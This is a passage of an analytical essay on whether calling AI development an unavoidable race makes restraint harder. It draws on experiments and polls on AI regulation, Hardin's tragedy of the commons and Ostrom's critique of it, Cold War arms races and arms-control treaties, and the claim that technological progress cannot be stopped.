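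The fatalistic article lowered recommendations to adopt the AI by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to put an average reader below roughly 61 per cent of the managers who had read nothing. Managers who read it recommended against the AI even when it was less biased than the existing process and the company promised six months of engineering work to improve it. They became more worried about lawsuits and bad publicity and less likely to take account of how the existing process performed, but they did not become convinced that engineers couldn't reduce the bias. Pessimism led to restraint here, the reverse of what the fatalism objection predicts. Believing that a danger in a product is impossible to fix is a reason not to use the product, whereas believing that rivals are impossible to stop can be a reason to join them.

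### What voters say about the race

Opinion polls measure what people think after years of hearing about the AI race, but they can't show how much that talk caused those views. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans surveyed rated the importance of their country leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. In June 2026, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats called American leadership in AI important (Pew Research Center, 2026).

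People who want their country to lead may still want rules. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports that a majority chose stricter rules, and that even among Republicans more people wanted regulation than opposed it. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll for a coalition of artists, though the coalition was campaigning for such rules. America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group that warned against restricting AI, found that the threat of Chinese leadership weakened support for restrictions, but that only a minority still favored rapid development.

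Voters elsewhere also want cooperation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, to choose between regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. They preferred safety to innovation on average, and international rules to national ones, most strongly for military AI. So talk of a race is unlikely to have made most of the public give up on regulation, although it may have made people less willing to campaign for it.

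*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test on 1,063 people in which messages about the risk of AI wiping out humanity mobilised people least, while messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. The extinction message may still have had a positive effect, so this result does not show that such messages make people passive. Researchers quoted in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* found that telling Americans that human-level AI could arrive within a few years hardly changed which policies they wanted. If people's views are that stable, a fatalistic message would probably not change them much either.

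### From players to companies and states

An essay would probably influence an AI company less than the laboratory results suggest. A student in the Wall Street Game knows almost nothing about her partner, so the name of the game is the best evidence she has. But an AI company can study its rivals' products, hire their former staff and watch what they spend on computers.

The difference between the Community and Stock Market games vanished when players moved in turn, because the second player could see what the first had done. Similarly, general pessimism about rivals should matter less to companies that can check whether a rival has paused before deciding whether to continue. It should matter most when each company has to guess what the others are doing. Much that matters is still hidden, such as how large a system a rival is training this month, so inspections might do more good than more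 hopeful essays.

Larger stakes don't necessarily make people less cooperative. On the American television show *Friend or Foe*, two contestants each secretly decided whether to share a prize or try to take it all. They chose to share about half the time, with an average of $2,800 at stake, and economists found that the size of the prize made no significant difference to how often they shared.

Wildschut and colleagues (2003) combined 130 comparisons and found that groups were more competitive towards each other than individuals were. One explanation is that people trust another group less than they trust another person. Boards and cabinets make decisions as groups, so a smaller share of them may be willing to cooperate if others do, and they may need more reassurance first. Even if a chief executive would feel guilty about betraying a partner, the company's shareholders would not. But if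 a company's payoffs are those of a stag hunt, it does best by cooperating when others do, so a forecast of what others will do can change its decision even if nobody there would feel guilty.

Survey results apply more easily to voters, because the respondents were voters. Voters don't choose whether to train a larger system, but an elected government needs some public support to sign a treaty or pass a law. The weapons experiments suggest that this support may weaken when a treaty would mean giving up something a rival is known to be building. In the polls on regulating AI companies, the threat of losing to China somewhat reduced support for the rules but didn't make rapid development popular.

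## What followed from treating the tragedy of the commons as inevitable

Experiments show what people do within an hour or a few weeks of reading something discouraging, but the tragedy of the commons has a much longer record. Garrett Hardin, the ecologist who predicted that herders would ruin a shared pasture, published his argument in December 1968. Economists, politicians and development agencies have used it ever since in disputes over who should control forests, grazing land and fish.

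### The herdsman's sum

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, took his example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. In it, a pasture is open to everyone. For centuries, war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and cattle low enough that there is plenty of grass. Then life becomes more settled, the herds grow, and the pasture reaches its limit. Each herdsman asks what he would gain from one more animal. He would keep all the money from selling it, which Hardin counts as +1. The extra grazing would leave less grass for everyone's cattle, but he would bear only his share of that loss, which Hardin counts as a fraction of −1. So he adds the animal, and then another, and so do the others. Hardin concludes that each is "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd without limit", and that freedom in a commons "brings ruin to all".

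Hardin's figures need a small correction. If an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner and does 1 unit of harm in total, the herdsmen as a group break even, so there is a tragedy only if the harm is larger. If ten herdsmen share the pasture and each extra animal does 2 units of harm, each herdsman bears 0.2 of it. The owner is 0.8 better off and the other nine are each 0.2 worse off, but once all ten have added an animal, each has gained 1 and lost 2. A selfish herdsman will hold back only when the total harm from an animal exceeds the number of herdsmen, so the threshold would fall from 10 to 2 if only two men shared the pasture.

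Hardin chose the word "tragedy" because it suggests that nobody can escape. He took this sense of the word from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought the essence of tragedy was the "remorseless working of things" rather than unhappiness. Years later, in his entry for the online encyclopedia Econlib, Hardin wrote that "inevitability justifies the epithet".

Hardin predicted tragedy only where the pasture is open to all and the herdsmen act independently. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected, and his examples were taxes, parking meters and laws against robbing banks. A village meeting that fines people for grazing too many cows would fit that description. He rejected appeals to conscience because he thought that anyone who responded would lose out to those who didn't, and would suspect the others of secretly thinking him a fool.

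### Two remedies, each called the only one

Many of Hardin's readers came away with a much shorter list of remedies. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected examples in the first chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990). In 1973 William Ophuls wrote that cooperation could not solve environmental problems and that people would need a Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. Robert Smith wrote in 1981 that private property was the only way to avoid the tragedy. By 1978 Hardin himself saw only two alternatives to the commons, private enterprise and socialism, and was prepared to use "whatever force may be required" to make the change stick. Ostrom pointed out that state control and private property cannot both be the only way.

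Both camps assumed that somebody from outside had to impose the solution. Ostrom objected to this "image of helpless individuals". The suspects in the prisoner's dilemma can't change their situation because the district attorney has locked them up, but herders can call a meeting. Theorists keep the rules of a game fixed to make it easier to analyse, and she thought it was dangerous for officials to assume that the rules were just as fixed in a real village.

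She also showed that an outside authority can make things worse. In her version of the pasture, two herders each earn 10 if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. The government then introduces a fine of 2 for overgrazing. If its inspectors never make a mistake, a herder who overgrazes earns at most 9, so both limit their herds. But suppose the inspectors judge each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise fine a herder who didn't overgraze or miss one who did. The table gives one herder's average earnings in that case.

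| | The other herder holds back | The other herder overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 9.4 | −1.6 |
| Overgraze | 9.6 | −1.4 |

Overgrazing is again the better choice whatever the other herder does, so both overgraze and end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than having no government. For the fine to work, the inspectors have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. A fine of 10 would lower this to 55 per cent, but herders who don't overgraze would lose an average of up to 4.5 each to wrongful fines. A small fine is enough for the King of the Lake in Alexander's fish-farm story because he always knows whose filter is off.

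Ostrom suggested a third possibility, which she said policy analysts had almost totally ignored. The herders could write their own contract and split the cost of hiring someone to enforce it. This is worthwhile for them as long as each herder's share is below 10. The Nintil blogger proposed a similar contract for the fish farmers, but Ostrom also noticed that the herders can do most of the watching themselves, because they are out on the pasture every day and know how much grass there is.

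### Forests, pastures and fish

Forests are the clearest example of the damage state control did. Ostrom (1999) reported in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* that many developing countries nationalised all their land and water during the 1950s and 1960s. Some villages had owned forests for generations and had strict rules about cutting wood. Those rules lost their legal standing, so the villagers could no longer keep outsiders out. Forestry departments wrote elaborate regulations but couldn't afford enough foresters to enforce them, and paid the ones they had so little that many took bribes. In practice anyone could use the state's forests, so a villager who left a tree standing for next year could expect somebody else to cut it first. Ostrom cited studies that documented this in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India.

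Where officials abolished villagers' rules for a forest because they believed villagers could not look after it, their belief was self-fulfilling. The villagers had been looking after the forest through those rules, and once the rules were gone, people began cutting too much. The damage seemed to prove the officials right, and someone who visited only afterwards would have seen the overuse Hardin described.

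Experts could also overlook rules that were still working. Ostrom describes engineers from the Asian Development Bank who recommended a large loan for an irrigation dam in Nepal's Chitwan valley. They had not noticed that farmers there already ran 85 irrigation systems and that most of the farmers harvested three crops a year. A study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal found that those the farmers had built from mud, stones and sticks produced significantly higher yields than the state's concrete and iron ones.

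Dividing up a pasture can also fail because rain is uneven. In Ostrom's example, rain falls on one part of a meadow this year and another part the next. Herders who share the whole meadow can follow the grass. If two herders each own half, one has more grass than his animals can eat while the other must overgraze his land, buy fodder or sell his animals. According to the economic historian Tirthankar Roy, some researchers had come to see herders' moving around as a sensible response to such conditions by the late 1990s.

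In 1998 the anthropologist David Sneath compared satellite images of neighbouring grasslands in Mongolia, Russia and China. About three quarters of the grassland had deteriorated in the Russian part, where the state had settled herders on collective farms, and more than a third in the Chinese part, where the government had divided much of the pasture among households. In Mongolia, where many herders still moved between shared pastures, about a tenth had deteriorated. The areas also differed in other ways, such as how much land people had ploughed, so ownership may not explain the whole difference.

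Fisheries provide the strongest evidence for dividing a commons. In the 1970s, countries began claiming the sole right to fish within 200 miles of their coasts, but Hardin noted that this still left each country with a commons of its own. New Zealand and Iceland later gave boat owners tradable shares of a fixed total catch. A permanent share gives its owner a reason to want more fish in the sea next year. In 2008, three American researchers found that, among more than 11,000 fisheries, those with such shares were about half as likely to have collapsed.

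Yet fishermen who make their own rules hardly ever set catch quotas. Ostrom reports that none of the 33 organised groups in one study of coastal fisheries, and none of the 30 traditional fishing societies in another, limited how many fish people could catch. Their rules covered where, when and with what equipment members could fish. Neighbours can easily see a boat in the wrong place, whereas a quota requires somebody to estimate the stock and count the catch.

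### How much of this was Hardin's doing?

Hardin gave a memorable name to an idea that was already popular, and he cannot have caused the nationalisations of the 1950s. The economist H. Scott Gordon had made the same argument about fisheries in 1954. Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957, eleven years before Hardin's paper, partly to take land from the Rana family, which had ruled the country for a century. Kenya began registering Maasai grazing land to groups of named owners in 1968, and many of these groups later split their land into private plots, but British officials had been recommending private title there since the 1950s.

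After 1968, people often used Hardin's paper to defend policies they already wanted. The historian Fabien Locher (2018), in *Debunking the Tragedy of the Commons*, writes that in the 1980s and 1990s the pasture story was popular with American administrations, international institutions and companies that promoted privatisation. At first, supporters of state control had cited it too. Because both groups could use the story, it probably didn't decide between their policies, but it may have helped both dismiss the option of leaving the users in charge. Locher (2013), in *Cold War Pastures*, found 4,320 scientific articles in English that had cited Hardin by 2012, and many readers will have learned from them that users left to themselves destroy what they share. Nobody can show that this belief is why the engineers in Chitwan overlooked 85 irrigation systems, but it is the sort of mistake one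 would expect from people who held it.

Hardin himself is the clearest example of someone acting on his argument. He lobbied Congress against sending food to poor countries because he thought their populations were already too large for the earth to support, according to Scientific American's *The Tragedy of the Tragedy of the Commons*. The United States went on sending food, but if Congress had acted on his forecast, people might have starved as a result.

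The fatalism objection is that people who believe in a trap stop looking for a way out, but this record supports a different charge. The officials who took over forests were fatalistic only about the villagers and were confident that their own remedy would work. Their belief in the trap led them to destroy the solution that villagers had already found.

### Commons that lasted

In the early 1970s, a few years after Hardin's paper, about 100 fishermen worked from small boats in Alanya, Turkey. Competition for the best spots was getting worse and sometimes turned violent. Ostrom describes the system their cooperative worked out over more than ten years to solve this. Every September the fishermen list the usable spots, spaced so that one net doesn't block the fish from the next, and draw lots for them. From September to January each boat moves one spot east every day, and after that one spot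 west, following the migration of the fish. Everyone gets a turn at the best spots. A cheat who goes to a good spot will find its rightful user already there early in the morning, ready to defend it. The few disputes that arise are settled at the local coffeehouse.

Alanya is a weaker reply to Hardin than it looks. Its fishing rules settle who fishes where and stop people wasting money and fuel racing for the best spots, but they don't limit the total catch. A better example is the Swiss village of Törbel, which also appears in Ostrom's book. A rule written there in 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Anyone could count the cows, and no single villager could gain by adding one more. The village's pastures were still productive when Ostrom wrote about them.

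Ostrom found that commons like these shared eight conditions. The users know who has a right to the resource. The rules suit the place, and the people who live under them can change them. Someone who answers to the users monitors how the resource is used. Punishments start small and increase for repeat offenders, and users can settle disputes cheaply. The government respects the users' right to organise, and where the resource is large, small groups belong to bigger ones.

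There is some statistical evidence for these conditions. In a study of 43 irrigation systems that Ostrom cites, the seven that didn't deliberately punish rule-breakers all performed poorly. Among 279 village councils that managed forests in the Kumaon region of India, the number of months a guard was on duty explained the state of the forest better than anything else the researchers measured. Fines for a first offence tended to be very low, which suggests that their main purpose isn't to frighten people. A guard also reassures villagers who will obey the rules if others do, and experiments with students suggest that such people are common. In Ostrom's terms, good rules can turn a dilemma into an assurance game, which is another name for a stag hunt.

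No one rule worked reliably everywhere, so a village can't succeed just by copying another's rules. The evidence is also biased toward successes, because a commons that has lasted for 500 years is much easier to study than one that failed in its third year and left no records. Ostrom included failures in her book and never claimed that users usually succeed, only that some do and others remain trapped. She wanted to know why, and complained that analysts who assume people cannot escape never ask that question.

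### Hardin's defence

Thirty years after his original paper, Hardin wrote in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998) that his "weightiest mistake" was leaving out the word "unmanaged". He now wrote that a managed commons might work or fail, but that in an unmanaged one "ruin is inevitable". In his Econlib entry, he accepted that some English villages had protected their pastures by limiting each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. He added that even an unmanaged commons can last while there is plenty for everyone, and that shame can keep order among up to about 150 people.

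Hardin's correction brings him much closer to Ostrom, because Törbel's commons is a managed one. It also makes his claim less interesting, since hardly anyone thinks people can take as much as they like of a scarce resource for ever. He recognised only two kinds of management even then, socialism and private enterprise, and the system in Alanya is neither. Officials who read the corrected version would still have had no reason to look for local rules before imposing their own.

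Unmanaged commons do collapse, and Hardin had examples. In 1974, satellite photographs of northern Africa showed a dark patch of 390 square miles that turned out to be a fenced private ranch, whose owners grazed a different fifth of it each year. Outside the fence, where nomads' herds grazed freely during a drought, the ground cover was gone. The comparison makes the ranch look a little better than it should, because its fence also kept the nomads' animals off good land and crowded them onto the rest. Fish stocks are a clearer case. On Georges Bank, off New England, catches of cod, flounder and haddock had fallen to a quarter of their 1960s level by 1989.

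A defender of Hardin can also say that Ostrom's villages are irrelevant because his real subject was population. He used the pasture only to illustrate what happens when numbers grow without limit, and the freedom he wanted people to give up was the freedom to have as many children as they liked. Locher accepts this reading but does not think it excuses Hardin. He documents that Hardin was a lifelong supporter of eugenics who in 1950 recommended sterilising people he called feeble-minded.

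The tragedy of the commons does happen on some pastures, but the claim that it is inevitable has held up badly for population growth. Hardin wrote that no prosperous population had kept its growth rate at zero for any length of time, and that appeals to conscience would not stop people having too many children. In 1968 women around the world had about five children on average, and they now have a little over two. China and India used force to bring their birth rates down, but Brazil didn't, and its average fell from about six to below two. Japan's population is shrinking. Parents there and in Brazil chose smaller families as more children survived and contraception became easier to get. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, so a Malthusian can still predict ruin, but Hardin was wrong that only coercion could slow the growth.

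### Rivals who are few, global, secretive and fast

Ostrom's results refute the claim that people in a commons can never save themselves, but they don't settle whether a particular set of rivals can. Most of the successes she studied involved neighbours who expected to go on living side by side. AI companies and governments are fewer and richer than the fishermen of Alanya, and much harder to monitor.

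Cooperation should be easier in small groups. In Hardin's sum, a herdsman stops adding animals once his share of the harm from one more exceeds his gain, so two rivals will stop much sooner than a thousand. The economist Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book taught many readers that large groups can't cooperate, made an exception for small ones. But Ostrom explains that he defined intermediate groups by how noticeable each member's actions are, not by the number of members. Five companies that hide what they are doing may therefore find it harder to cooperate than fifty fishermen on the same bay.

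The lack of a world government is a more serious difficulty. The fishermen of Alanya leave a signed copy of their list with the mayor and the police each year, and a national law gives cooperatives authority over local arrangements. In Maine, gangs of lobster fishermen defend their territories by destroying intruders' traps, but when stocks fell in the 1920s, enough of them obeyed the conservation rules only after the state threatened to close the fishery. In Washington State, 21 Native American tribes manage salmon together with the state government. Ostrom writes that the state's involvement makes it "safe" for each group to protect the fish, because each knows that the others are doing the same. She lists resources too large for any local group to control among the limits of self-government, since a group that can't keep others out has no reason to restrain itself.

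Whaling shows that inspection can work between a few governments that distrust each other, even after one of them has cheated. Hardin listed whales among the victims of the freedom of the seas. The whaling countries signed a treaty in 1946 and set up a commission to limit catches, but each country's inspectors watched its own ships. The Soviet Union killed about 180,000 whales that it didn't report. The cheating largely stopped after 1972, when members of the commission began putting foreign observers on board. A ban on commercial whaling followed in the 1980s, and humpback whales, among others, have recovered strongly. By the time of the ban, most countries had little money left to make from whaling, so they gave up little by agreeing to stop. Countries that still expect to make a fortune from a technology will find it harder to agree to stop.

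Speed may be the greatest difference. Ostrom mentions change that comes too quickly for people to adjust as one reason some groups stay trapped. The fishermen of Alanya needed more than ten years of trial and error, and the whaling countries took 26 years to put observers on one another's ships. Local users can learn by trial and error because they live in many separate places. When one village's rules fail, it loses its forest, and its neighbours learn from the mistake. If rivals building the same dangerous technology made a very bad mistake, there would be no unaffected neighbour to learn from it. They would do better to test inspections and limited agreements early, on systems that can do little harm, than to wait until they need a complete treaty.

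## Arms races driven by mistaken beliefs about a rival

Governments have several times armed against threats that turned out to be much smaller than they thought. These episodes are evidence about whether believing in a race can start one, and they involve generals and presidents rather than students in experiments with small stakes. The evidence is hard to interpret because most of the misjudged rivals really were hostile.

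### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how countries that all want peace can end up arming against one another. Bars on a house's windows protect it without threatening the neighbours, but a navy built to protect a country's shipping can also raid its neighbours' coasts. Much of what a country does to feel safer therefore makes other countries less safe, a problem Jervis called the security dilemma.

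The dilemma is worse when officials don't know they are in it. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the new NATO alliance. Anyone who reasons this way will take a rival's alarm as proof that it plans to attack.

Jervis also found an early case of officials overlooking restraint as an option. In a 1903 memorandum, British army officials considered whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. They described what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and they favoured building, but they never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. By their reasoning, the two railways would cancel out, so Britain and Russia would have been just as safe without them and would have saved the money.

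Jervis wrote that a hunter in a stag hunt who says he suspects the others makes them expect him to desert, which makes them more likely to desert themselves. This is a small example of the fatalism objection. But he thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma most strongly, and that fear depends on more than what people say. A country that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country could safely wait, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Jervis recommended inspections, and breaking one large deal into many small ones so that a single betrayal does little harm.

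Many scholars of international relations go further than Jervis and hold that states must compete because no government stands above them. They call this condition anarchy, and they say it leads each state to rely on itself for protection, which they call self-help. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, accepted that states in his day mostly behaved this way but denied that anarchy was the cause. He regarded self-help as an institution that exists because states have learned to treat one another that way. British missiles, for instance, have never meant the same to the United States as Soviet ones.

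Wendt's argument counts against the prediction that states will always race, but it is much less useful to an official who has to decide whether to disarm this year. Wendt himself said that each individual faces institutions as more or less coercive facts, and a state that unilaterally starts trusting its enemies may not survive to see the institution change.

### The bomb Germany wasn't building

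In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. The US Army took over the American work in the summer of 1942. The effort, known as the Manhattan Project, cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak.

In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, because his armaments chief and his physicists thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. German scientists went on with a small research programme, but the Americans spent the next three years racing against a country that had more or less given up (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

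Belfield and Ruhl think the American scientists were nevertheless right to push ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. As a rough illustration, suppose that letting Hitler have the only atomic bomb would have been 50 times as bad as building one unnecessarily, and that an American bomb would have prevented the harm. Building was then worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb was above 2 per cent, so a government could sensibly build one even if it turned out to be wrong about its rival.

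The scientists' fear of a German bomb explains the start of the Manhattan Project better than its continuation. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but hardly anyone followed him. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan, which nobody seriously thought was close to building one. By then the project had other justifications, including the war in the Pacific and the prospect of a contest with Stalin.

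The project also spurred the Soviet Union to build a bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin. Spies then passed on American designs, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Belfield and Ruhl argue that it could not have done so as quickly without American secrets to steal. It would probably have built one eventually, because physicists everywhere had known about fission since early 1939.

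### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellites. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, reports that the agency's analysts were treating this boast as fact by June. The table compares the forecast that American intelligence agencies made a few months later with the number of Soviet launchers analysts eventually established.

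| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Even the lowest US forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. Yet the US intelligence agencies had rejected the idea of a Soviet crash programme, and only the Air Force thought the Soviets were seeking decisive superiority. Analysts saw Soviet engineers repeatedly testing their first ICBM and assumed that the army would deploy it widely. But the missile was cumbersome, its super-cooled fuel could not stay in it for long, and the Soviets had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design.

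Evidence available at the time counted against the forecast. Analysts calculated that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and apart from the test range they could not confirm a single launch site. They said this was partly because American U-2 spy planes had not photographed much of the country. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, and the flights stopped.

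Kennedy took advantage of the uncertainty in his 1960 presidential campaign by claiming that the Soviets were pulling ahead. The first American satellite photographs of the Soviet Union arrived in August 1960, and in April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, lowered the estimated number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still put it at about 50. Belfield and Ruhl repeat the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg's claim that this estimate counted "exactly four", but that figure comes from later analysis.

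Khrushchev helped provoke an American missile build-up by pretending that the Soviet Union was ahead. Belfield and Ruhl worry that governments could make the same mistake about AI, because a country can fake progress in software more easily than a missile base.

### What the mistakes changed

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled in a WGBH interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that it took him three or four weeks in early 1961 to discover that the missile gap was in America's favour. He remembered about 6,000 American strategic warheads against 300 Soviet ones. The build-up went on anyway. His speech *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967) listed 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers and 656 launchers on submarines among the American forces. He said he preferred missiles chiefly because they were fast and there was no known defence against them, which had nothing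 to do with a gap. But he conceded in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The mistake probably made the American force grow larger and sooner, but Eisenhower's government had already begun the missile programme.

The effect of the American belief in a missile gap on the Soviets is harder to judge. They were going to build a large force in any case, though perhaps not as large or as quickly. According to the 1961 estimate, they had begun work on a better missile in about 1958, before Kennedy's build-up, and their leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. The estimate also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the later count of 91 fell within that range. But the mistaken belief may have helped to create a real gap several years later. In October 1961 the American government announced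 that it was well ahead. A year later Khrushchev was secretly putting missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

The United States did not always overestimate Soviet forces. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter reviewed the Pentagon's 1960s forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers and found that most had been too low. The American total stopped growing in 1967, but the Soviets kept building. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, complained in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". If mistaken fear had been the main cause of the race, the race should have slowed when Americans became too optimistic.

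Historians can't test how the 1950s would have gone without Khrushchev's boasts, but they can compare the reasons officials gave with what those officials did once they knew better. In both cases the mistaken belief helped to start or speed up an effort that continued after the belief had collapsed, because by then there were factories, budgets and a new enemy or a real one. This is good evidence for the objection's third premise, that expecting a rival to race makes governments race, but weak evidence about fatalism. The physicists feared that Germany was ahead, and the senators feared that the Soviets were, but neither group thought the outcome was settled. Their beliefs also came from secrecy, boasts and leaked estimates, not from a theory about why countries are bound to compete.

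### The Thucydides Trap

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison did offer such a theory, which makes the dispute over his work a closer parallel to the one over the Moloch essay. In a 2015 article in *The Atlantic* and his book *Destined for War* (2017), he drew on the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's growth and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison identified sixteen cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. He concluded that, on their current course, the United States and China were much more likely to fight in the coming decades than most people realised.

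Some critics of Graham Allison's "Thucydides Trap" doubted that his historical cases were alike or that he had read Thucydides correctly. Others said the theory was dangerous even if sound, because it could lead Washington and Beijing to prepare for war. Joseph Nye had long warned that believing conflict is inevitable can become one of its main causes. Xi Jinping said in Seattle in 2015 that there was no such trap, but that great powers might create one for themselves if they kept miscalculating.

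Allison answered that he wrote the book to prevent the war. He thought Thucydides exaggerated in calling war inevitable. In his view, the four peaceful cases, including the Cold War, showed that leaders could avoid it, and the last part of the book explains how they did. His forecast is therefore conditional, but the title is easier to remember than the condition, and many more people will have seen the title than read the last part. Nobody has shown that the book made war more or less likely. Xi told President Biden in November 2024 that the Thucydides Trap was not a historical inevitability, so at least one of the two leaders was using the phrase to argue for restraint.

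### When trust was the mistake

Governments that worry about provoking an arms race can also misjudge a rival by trusting it. Jervis gave the example of British leaders in the 1930s. They blamed the First World War partly on needless hostility and treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, a policy that would have suited a Germany that wanted peace.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case since then. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, and tens of thousands of people eventually took part. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66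 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

Even here a mistaken belief may have played a part. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. American double agents had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of secret weapons research. When Alibek toured the old American facilities in December 1991, he found them abandoned, and he defected the following year. Better information would not necessarily have kept the Soviets honest, since they could have asked for inspections and didn't. The United States lost little by keeping its word because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, but a country that had given up its only means of defence would have been in much greater danger.

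### Rivals who limited a race they believed in

The Cold War also produced agreements between governments that distrusted each other. In June 1967 McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as bemused and quotes McNamara from the same month on the "insane road we are both following". Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting each to two missile-defence sites, and another agreement froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors watch.

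The agreements came late and left large gaps. The 1972 freeze covered launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile. The deepest cuts followed the end of the Cold War, when the two countries had much less to compete over. They had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and now have about 11,000, including those awaiting dismantling. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

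The United States and the Soviet Union signed the missile-defence treaty and the biological weapons convention within weeks of each other, but violations of the first were easier to detect. American satellites, the same kind of source that had disproved the supposed missile gap, could look for forbidden missile defences but could not see what scientists at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, were growing. In 1983 the satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. After years of denials, the Soviets admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

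## Is the AI race unavoidable?

The Americans and the Soviets limited missile defences because each preferred accepting limits to building another round. AI companies and governments may not share that preference. If each does better by racing no matter what the others do, as in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the race would be unavoidable, and the fatalism objection's third premise, that expecting a race leads people to race, would be false.

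### The case that nobody can stop it

The boldest version of this view covers technology in general. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley and say that any barriers people put in its way "will only delay the inevitable". The three run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to join them. According to Fortune, all three came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress.

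The essay's main evidence is that people often invent the same things independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole societies converge too. When Cortés arrived, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years, and they had irrigation, tax officials and a standing army. The essay also quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought it was normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently.

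People have rejected some technologies, but the essay argues that these cases don't show AI can be stopped. Americans could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal and gas heat homes about as well, whereas nothing replaces a nuclear weapon. A cloned child would take decades to give any country an advantage, so a generation without human cloning is little evidence that countries can resist a technology that brings quick gains. The essay concludes that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming gains, as AI that can do any job does.

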